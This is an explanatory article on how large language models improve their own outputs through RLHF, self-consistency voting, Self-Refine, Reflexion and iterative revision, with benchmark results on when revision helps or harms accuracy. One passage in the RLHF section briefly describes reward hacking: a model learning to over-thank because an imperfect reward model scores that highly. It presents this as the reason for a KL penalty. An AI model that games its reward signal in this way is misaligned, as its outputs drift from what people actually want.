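# Self-improvement of large language models by fine-tuning, implicit human preferences and iterative prompting

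## What does it mean for a language model to improve itself?

Self-improvement uses a large language model's own outputs, judgements or revisions to improve its answers or the model itself. A model may criticise and rewrite a draft, train on the best of its own answers, or learn what people prefer from records of their choices. Researchers pursue these methods mainly because they need little new human labelling. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% dated from 2026, although their search favoured recent work. They also found that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play") groups together work with very different aims.

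### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different continuations only twenty tokens long. Each answer is one draw from the possible continuations. The same model may give a reasonable probability to a better answer that it did not draw, and much of self-improvement consists of finding that answer.

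A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing the first word of an email from three options: "Hi" with a score of 2, "Dear" with 1 and "Send" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Hi" to 87% and drops "Send" below 2%, while raising it to 2 lowers "Hi" to 51% and raises "Send" to 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out, changing the temperature does not change the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine the scores.

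Because a language model draws its answers at random, it can produce different solutions to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many worked solutions to one question and took the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning. This method is called majority voting or self-consistency. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, give the example of a restaurant bill with one appetiser at 10 dollars, four main courses at 20 dollars each and a 20% tip. Two of three sampled solutions arrive at 108 dollars. The third leaves out the appetiser and arrives at 96, so the majority answer is 108.

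The vote over forty samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without telling the model which answers were right. The vote works only where final answers can match one another, and it selects a wrong answer when most of the samples share the same mistake.

### How human judgement enters the weights

A newly built model has learned only to continue text from the internet and other large collections. Turning it into an assistant takes further training. The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

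OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce target answers. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and training adjusted the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

Writing answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. Every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser, and such pairs are what researchers call preference data. From them OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, training minimises

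$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus becomes a predicted probability. A gap of zero means that a person is equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 2 means that a person will choose the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time.

The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model answered some 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and training moved the weights towards answers with high scores. The quantity that training maximises has a second term:

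$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The penalty grows as the new model favours answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is needed because a reward model only approximates human preferences. For instance, if its training pairs favoured courtesy, it might give its highest score to an email that says thank you six times, and without the penalty the new model would learn to write such emails.

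The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from its untuned predecessor, GPT-3, which has 175 billion. However, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so preference data is a noisy record of what people want. Later methods are simpler. Direct preference optimisation, for example, adjusts the weights directly from the compared pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

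### Why reduce the human part

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that expert-written data is expensive and hard to scale, and that the difficulty grows as models get better. Once a model performs about as well as the people who grade it, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it further.

The claim that human feedback is costly is easy to accept. InstructGPT needed a trained team and tens of thousands of prompts, even though a careful layperson could judge most of the tasks. Far fewer people can tell which of two long proofs contains an error. The claim that human feedback limits a model to human level rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies unevenly. People can often check an answer they could not have produced, such as a program they can run against tests. The limit matters most where checking an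 answer is about as hard as writing it.

### Better answers or better weights

A language model can improve its answer to one request or the weights that produce all its answers. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, treat this distinction as more important than whether the criticism came from the model or from an outside tool. Revising an answer helps with that request but leaves the model unchanged. Changing the weights has a lasting effect, but it requires access to them and computing power for training, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. For example, InstructGPT got worse at several standard language tests during RLHF until OpenAI mixed some of the original training text back in.

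Some authors use "self-improvement" only for changes to the weights, as does *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text. Most of the literature also uses the word for improving answers through iterative prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. Some systems fall between the two, keeping notes, tools or instructions in the software around the model without changing its weights.

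### Three families and one email

Suppose a user asks a model for a short email requesting data from a colleague named Ashley, and the model's first draft reads "Send me the data ASAP". *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how human writers revise.

**Iterative prompting** revises this one draft. Self-Refine, proposed by Madaan and colleagues, prompts the same model to give specific feedback on its draft and then to revise the draft using that feedback. The feedback might be that the draft sounds curt and has no greeting, and the revision might be "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The cycle can repeat, and each round takes more computation. If another user makes the same request tomorrow, the model starts again from the curt draft.

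**Fine-tuning on the model's own outputs** aims to make the model write the better email on its first attempt. The model writes several emails, say 32, for this request and for each of thousands of similar ones. A selection rule picks the good ones, and supervised fine-tuning uses them as target answers. How well this works depends on the selection rule. LMSI, the method in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, selects by majority vote. This works for the restaurant bill but not for the email, because 32 courteous emails will all be worded differently. Selecting emails requires something that can score free text, such as a reward model or a model judge (a language model that scores or compares answers).

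**Learning from implicit preferences** means learning from people's choices rather than from a rubric, a list of what makes an answer good. A set of preference pairs will include many cases where someone picked a polite message over a brusque one, even though nobody wrote "be polite to colleagues" in a rubric. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, PIT, that uses such pairs to train a model to take a request and a draft and return a version people would be more likely to prefer. Given Ashley's email, the model should soften the tone without being told to. Users also express preferences during ordinary use, such as when they send the second version unedited or ask for another try.

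The families overlap. In PIT, as in iterative prompting, the model rewrites drafts, but it learns how to do so in training. A model can also be fine-tuned on answers that it first improved by rewriting.

### How much of it is "self"

In every family people still supply something.

| Family and example | What changes | What people still supply | What people need not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative prompting (Self-Refine) | One answer | The request; example prompts that show feedback and revision | Training data, answer keys, preference pairs |
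| Fine-tuning on own outputs (LMSI) | The weights | Training questions; a few worked solutions as example prompts | Answer keys |
| Implicit preferences (PIT) | The weights of a model that rewrites drafts | Prompts and preference pairs | A written rubric |

The amount of human input also varies within a family of methods. Unlike LMSI, some related methods use an answer key so that only solutions with the right result enter the training data. In some LMSI experiments, the model also wrote additional questions and its own example prompts, which further reduced the human input. PIT needs no new labels if a developer already has the pairs used to train a reward model, although somebody had to produce those pairs.

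Definitions of self-improvement conflict over how much outside help they allow. Yang and colleagues require autonomy, meaning that once someone has started the process, it runs by itself without continuing human annotation or correction. They also require continuity, meaning that each round builds on the results of the last. Their definition allows help from teacher models, reward models and automatic checkers.

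In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define self-improvement much more strictly. A model must evaluate and refine its own generations without external feedback, guided only by a score it produces itself. They stress that this process cannot create information the model lacks, only make existing information easier to extract. Training against unit tests, which run the model's code and report failures, counts as self-improvement by Yang's definition but not by Huang's. A single round of voting and fine-tuning meets Huang's definition because it uses no outside signal, but it fails Yang's because it is not continuous.

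The strict usage matters when interpreting experiments. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) applies it to rewriting, where "intrinsic" self-correction means that the same model writes, criticises and revises without tools, answer keys or human comments. If accuracy rises after a test result has shown the model where it went wrong, the experiment is evidence that the model can use a correction, but not that it could have found the mistake unaided. Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on correct answers in this way.

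Even the strictest form of self-improvement relies on earlier human input. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, examine methods that raise accuracy without labels for the task at hand. They argue that the supervision comes from the pretrained model, which absorbed it from its training text, and that the methods are semi-supervised when pretraining is counted as part of the process.

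### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a more ambitious idea, in which a system gets better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined it as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for it by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The three families do not meet this test in their usual form. A model that has trained on its own emails may supply better emails for another round, but it does not change the procedure people wrote for sampling, selecting and training. There is little direct evidence on revised procedures. Liu and colleagues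 describe one system, MetaRSI-v1, that gained 7.2 points in its second round with an updated improvement procedure and 4.9 with the old one, from the same starting point. Further gains shrank with both procedures. In a comparable test of another system, AIDE², the new and old procedures finished at about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart. AI companies use the term loosely, and some apply it to any AI contribution to building the next model. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in September 2026, under human supervision.

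## How does a model improve an answer by criticising and rewriting it?

Self-Refine, the method behind the email to Ashley, uses one model to draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. It needs only prompts, so it also works with commercial models whose weights users cannot access.

### The three prompts

Each job has its own prompt with a few worked examples. The generation prompt shows requests with good answers, the feedback prompt shows drafts with criticism, and the refinement prompt shows drafts, criticism and improved versions. Madaan and colleagues wrote many of these examples themselves. They wanted feedback that identifies the exact phrase or line at fault and proposes a change. For example, when a program adds the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop, useful feedback identifies the loop as the reason the program is slow and suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2.

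Let $x$ be the request, $y_0$ the first draft and $M$ the model. In round $t$ the model writes feedback $f_t$ and then a new draft $y_{t+1}$:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}},\; x,\; y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}},\; x,\; y_0,\; f_0,\; \dots,\; y_t,\; f_t)$$

The model sees only the request and the latest draft when it writes a critique. When it rewrites the draft, it also sees every earlier draft and critique, which helps it avoid repeating a mistake. The rewriting prompt therefore grows with each round and takes more compute to process.

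The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. The last draft normally becomes the answer, but when a task has several criteria, a rewrite can improve the draft on one and make it worse on another. In one run, the model wrote four successive acronyms for a long title and scored them 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For tasks with several criteria, Self-Refine therefore returns the highest-scoring draft.

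### Two rounds on a restaurant review

One test task was to reverse the sentiment of a review. GPT-4 received the sentence "The food was amazing, I loved it!!" and had to make it very negative. Its first draft was "The food was atrocious, I absolutely hated it!"

In the first round, GPT-4's feedback was that "atrocious" and "absolutely hated" already made the review very negative, but that it should be even more negative. In the rewrite, which began "The food was so abysmal, it was a nightmare to even taste it!", the diner also regretted every bite. The second critique was that "abysmal" and "nightmare" were good choices, but that the review should be more negative still. In the second rewrite, the food was "absolutely revolting".

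GPT-4 then criticised this version too, but incorrectly. Its feedback was that the review was not very negative because it contained "amazing" and "loved it", but these words appear only in the original sentence.

The first draft already met the request, and the later rounds only made it more extreme. The prompt probably encouraged this, since one of its examples contains praise for a review for being as negative as possible, followed by a demand for another attempt. So the examples in the prompt influence what the model treats as an improvement, even though nobody labels its drafts.

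### Results from 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

| Task | Judge or measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Model judge's preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | GPT-4's preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-4's preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
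| Code readability | Share of well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Automatic check for required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Share of programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Answer key | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first three rows show how often the judge preferred each version, with ties making up any remainder. The two dialogue figures, 25.4 and 74.6, add up to 100, so the refined response won about three comparisons in four. These figures do not measure how much better the responses became. The paper names GPT-3.5 as the dialogue judge in one appendix and GPT-4 in another. Human annotators compared 100 of the GPT-4 dialogue pairs and favoured the refined response in 54, the original in 16 and neither in 30. This is still a clear lead for the refined responses, though smaller than the one the model judge gave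 them.

The choice of measure matters even more for sentiment reversal. With GPT-3.5, the refined reviews won 30.4% of comparisons and the initial rewrites won 8.8%. Self-Refine mostly made the reviews more vivid, and a standard sentiment classifier showed almost no difference between the two versions. Among reviews meant to be negative, it classified 92% of the initial rewrites and 93.6% of the refined ones as negative.

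Constrained generation offers firmer evidence because a program can check whether a sentence includes the 20 to 30 concepts on a list. A first draft easily leaves some out, and the model can find the missing ones by comparing the draft with the list.

A model has no such list to check a mathematical solution against, and it can miss its own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although it solved only about 75% of the problems, so it approved most of its wrong solutions. When Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to send only wrong solutions back for revision, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. It had not improved without the key. GPT-4 reached 93.8% with the key.

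### What the critique contributes

A rewrite might help simply because the model gets another try. To test this, Madaan and colleagues replaced the specific feedback with a generic remark, such as a request to make the code more efficient, or removed it.

| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
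| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results on all three tasks, but only sentiment reversal depended on it heavily. For code optimisation, repeated rewriting without critique came within three points of the full Self-Refine method. In another comparison, ChatGPT produced four separate answers without feedback. Human judges preferred the Self-Refine output to all four, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gains on these tasks.

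When the method failed, the cause was usually poor feedback. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in code optimisation and mathematics. In 61% of them the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it put the error in the wrong place. Only 6% came from a poor rewrite based on good feedback. The rewriting step was fairly robust, since the model corrected its answer despite partly wrong feedback in a third of the successful cases they examined.

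Weaker models struggled both to criticise and to rewrite answers. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when it was given good feedback, it tended to repeat its draft or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's drafts, the score in mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved about 75% of the same problems by itself, so a user with access to both would have done better to ask ChatGPT directly.

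### Reflexion and lessons between attempts

Noah Shinn and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023) proposed a related method for agents, programs in which a language model takes actions and observes the results. The agent attempts a task and receives a success-or-failure signal or a score from its environment. The model then writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program adds it to the prompt. The agent then starts the task again, rather than editing its earlier attempt as Self-Refine does.

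Suppose an agent in a simulated house fails to put a clean cup on a table because it never washed the cup, and the environment reports only that it failed. The lesson might be "wash the cup before taking it to the table", which the agent can follow next time. Stored lessons take up room in the prompt, so developers limit them. A version for home automation in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) writes a new plan whenever the reward is zero and keeps only the latest three.

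Reflexion raised success on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines in 12 learning steps. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Shinn and colleagues reported 91% correct, against 80% for GPT-4. These gains relied on external feedback from the environment, so they are not evidence of intrinsic self-correction. The model does have to work out what went wrong, because the feedback does not include a diagnosis.

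### Rewriting with newer models

Later models might be better critics than GPT-4 was in 2023. Many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and often check and correct themselves as they reason. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains. The problems include Korean university essay questions, California bar exam questions and advanced mathematics.

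Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about ten on average, such as whether a proof gives a specific counterexample. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers revised them. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the list, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. GPT-4.1's marks agreed with those of human experts 90% of the time, and the experts considered 96% of the checklist items they reviewed appropriate.

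Each model gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times. In self-refinement, the model's instructions were to stop if nothing was left to improve and otherwise to keep refining. In guided refinement, the prompt listed the checklist items that the previous answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
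|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Self-refinement raised no model's score by more than 2.6 points and lowered many models' scores, partly because revisions can spoil correct material. With guidance, most of the large models passed the great majority of problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to find what needs correcting. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking which items it had failed, its final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. When models received only half of the checklist as feedback, they fixed most of those items but made little progress on the rest.

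The guided scores probably overstate how well models can repair an answer, because the feedback comes from the same checklist used for scoring. Some checklist items even reveal the solution. One biology problem asks which three of eight statements are correct, and its checklist lists them as 1, 4 and 8. A model that receives this item as feedback only has to copy the numbers. Ordinary criticism reveals less, and models do not always act on it. According to *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that models can keep a wrong answer despite targeted criticism written with access to the correct one.

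The self-refinement scores test Self-Refine only indirectly, because the prompt asks for a better answer without first requesting a written critique and contains no examples of good feedback. It therefore resembles the "no feedback" condition of 2023, although a reasoning model may criticise its draft before rewriting it. DeepSeek-R1 did less of this in later turns. Its reasoning shrank by about 70% after the first answer, and it mostly confirmed what it had already written. Lee and colleagues accept that other prompts or a higher limit on answer length could change the results. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for newer ones.

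Results also varied by subject. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points from self-refinement and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both improved little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Simply telling a model to try again can therefore help sometimes, but it is unreliable as a general method.

### How many rounds pay

In the 2023 experiments, most of the gain came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the score for constrained generation rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds, with gains of 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points. The score for code optimisation rose by 5.0 points in the first round and 0.9 in each of the next two.

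Studies from 2026 find a similar pattern when the model receives the results of running its output. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns questions into database queries. It runs each query, asks a model whether the query matches the question, and revises the instructions for whichever stage caused an error. On BIRD, a set of questions about complex databases, GPT-5's score rose from 56.2% to 67.8% in three rounds and then levelled off. On the easier Spider set, two small models gained substantially in three rounds but lost 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth. In some cases, the model had invented a table or condition in an early round and then kept refining the query around it.

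More specific feedback still gave better results. GPT-4o scored 65.2% on BIRD when the feedback identified the faulty part of the query, and 61.0% when the feedback indicated little more than that the query was wrong.

In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to written instructions for an agent that uses software tools. A small model with 4 billion weights, trained for the job, read records of the agent's attempts and revised the instructions. The agent completed 67.3% of its tasks with the original instructions, 70.7% after one revision, 76.6% after two and 75.3% after three. The last drop is about two tasks in a test of 150, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the third revision clearly brought no benefit. The records helped only when the revising model could interpret them. When the same small model revised the instructions before its training, the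 agent completed 66.6% of its tasks, slightly fewer than with the originals. With larger general-purpose models in the same role, without special training, it completed between 69.9% and 75.3%.

The form in which a model receives results can matter as much as the number of rounds. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised the code that controls an agent. Without results from the environment, the revisions made the agent's total reward collapse. With a written analysis of the agent's behaviour, the reward stayed above 839 through all four revisions. With the complete table of raw results, the reward was also high but less steady, falling to 415.4 at the second revision. The analysis used about a quarter as many input tokens as the table.

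The best number of rounds also depends on the model. In *TableSeek* (2026), a system that searches large collections of tables for evidence, Qwen3-30B raised its hit rate from 0.201 to 0.392 over seven rounds. GLM-Z1 made nearly all of its progress in the first round, and the next seven raised its rate only from 0.206 to 0.225. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar difference between agents that operate a computer and revise their plans after each set of attempts. GPT-5 improved in both rounds, while Kimi did slightly worse in the second than in the first but stayed above its starting point.

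Some systems improve their answers without any outside signal. In ReState, a method for models that reason about images and text, the same model re-examines and updates its reasoning. According to *From Stages to States* (2026), one round added 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points on a difficult test and at most 0.5 on an easier one, after which scores levelled off.

Developers often set a low limit on the number of rounds. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system that edits code and runs real tests after each change, stops after three rounds because earlier work on program repair found that further rounds cost more, improved the code less and sometimes made it worse. A fixed limit suits tasks where nobody can tell whether the latest version is better. Where tests can measure each version, a developer can allow more rounds and keep the best result.

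## When does rewriting make an answer worse?

Rewriting can correct a wrong answer, but it can also make a correct one wrong. Both kinds of change can occur even when the overall score stays flat, as GPT-4's did in mathematics with Self-Refine.

### The arithmetic of revision

On a test with right and wrong answers, accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the wrong answers put right, minus the right answers spoiled. Stav and colleagues, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured each part for five models, which revised their own answers without outside information. One test was the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 35.0% of the questions correctly. Its revisions fixed answers to 12.75% of all questions and spoiled answers to 13.25%:

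$$35.0 + 12.75 - 13.25 = 34.5$$

More than a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy moved by half a point.

Another test used Boolean satisfiability problems, or SAT for short (no relation to the American college exam). The model receives a logical formula made of many clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Here Mistral Large nearly doubled its score:

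$$34.6 + 32.5 - 2.1 = 65.0$$

The balance depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let $A$ be the accuracy before revision, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $\gamma$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

$$A' = A(1-\gamma) + (1-A)\,c$$

so revision helps only if $(1-A)\,c$ is larger than $A\gamma$. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and spoils just 2% of its right answers. That costs 1.9 points, and to break even the model must fix 38% of its few wrong answers.

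Those remaining errors may also be the hardest to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, which a second look can catch, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's errors more often came from setting up the problem wrongly or from faulty logic. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% by the third round of reflection, while DeepSeek's levelled off at 20% after the first.

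*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to analyse single steps and pairs of steps, and notes that Liu and Meng independently built a model of repeated revision on them in the same year. If the correction rate $c$ and the corruption rate $\gamma$ stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy towards $c/(c+\gamma)$ from any starting point. Haiku's rates on BBEH were about 20% and 38%, which gives a limit of 34%, so further rounds would not have helped. Mistral's rates on SAT were about 50% and 6%, which gives 89%. In practice the rates seldom stay constant, because revision fixes the easiest errors first.

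### The original objection

Early papers reported large gains from self-correction in reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the use of the answer key. The earlier experiments had used the key to decide when to stop revising, so the model revised only wrong answers and had no chance to spoil a right one.

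Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the key. They asked the model to answer, review its answer and describe any problems, then answer again using the review. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | With key |
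|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. The models sometimes caught real mistakes. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends to a party and prepares 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave 18 dollars instead of 24. When asked to find problems with its answer, it corrected the mistake. But across GSM8K, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded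 that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

The prompt probably caused much of the collapse on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, and a request to find problems may push the model towards one of them. But Llama 2 still fell to 37.5% with the more neutral instruction that its answer might be either correct or incorrect. The wording mattered more on GSM8K, where after one round Llama 2 scored 58.0% when asked to verify its answer and 43.5% with the neutral instruction. None of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 raised its score above its first answer's.

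The evidence that revision does harm is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, it lost between 0.5 and 3.5 points, or one to seven answers, depending on the prompt and the round. For this model, it is safer to conclude that revision brought no benefit than that it did clear harm.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation could be better used. They compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's solutions, with a majority vote over the same number of responses. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one response. With nine responses, it scored 83.0% using debate and 88.2% using a majority vote. Most of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from having several attempts, though the comparison does not cover a single model revising its own draft. Huang and colleagues also found unfair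 comparisons in published work, including vague first prompts that made improvement easy.

### Where checking is easier than solving

Stav and colleagues reply that the value of revision depends on the task. Finding values that satisfy a long SAT formula is hard, but the model can easily check a proposed solution by going through the clauses one at a time, which they instructed it to do in their revision prompt. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, and every figure is a percentage of all questions.

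| Model | SAT: before | Fixed | Spoiled | After | BBEH: before | Fixed | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 | 27.75 | 8.5 | 9.75 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 12.75 | 13.25 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.25 | 42.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.75 | 47.75 |
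| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

On SAT, the models changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones, and revision removed about two thirds of their errors on average. Results on BBEH were mixed. After revision, Mistral got five fewer questions right out of 400 and Haiku two fewer, losses so small that they are better read as a lack of benefit than as harm.

Stav and colleagues then asked two language models to score each of the 23 tasks in BBEH from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. They compared these scores with the average gain from revision, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision added 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 12.7 on time arithmetic, but took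 away 4.3 points on film recommendations, where the model has little to check or work out.

These correlations leave a lot unexplained. Logic-grid puzzles showed the largest gain despite scoring only 36 for verifiability, and accuracy on geometric shapes fell by 2.1 points even though the task scored 90 for reasoning. The correlations are also weaker for most individual models than for the average, and both scores are language models' ratings of the tasks.

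A gain from a very low starting score can also be a poor sign of self-knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones (8.5 of the original 13.5 points). Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change. The same behaviour would sharply lower the score of a model that started at 80%.

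In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved. Frequent changes are thus a warning sign, but the new answers may still be better than the old ones.

These results weaken the claim that models cannot correct themselves at all. They do not answer the objection about compute, because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with several independent attempts. Where checking is as mechanical as in SAT, a short program can do it more reliably than a language model.

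### Errors the model overlooks

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that objects to the user's error but accepts the same error in its own reply evidently knows enough to correct it.

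Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

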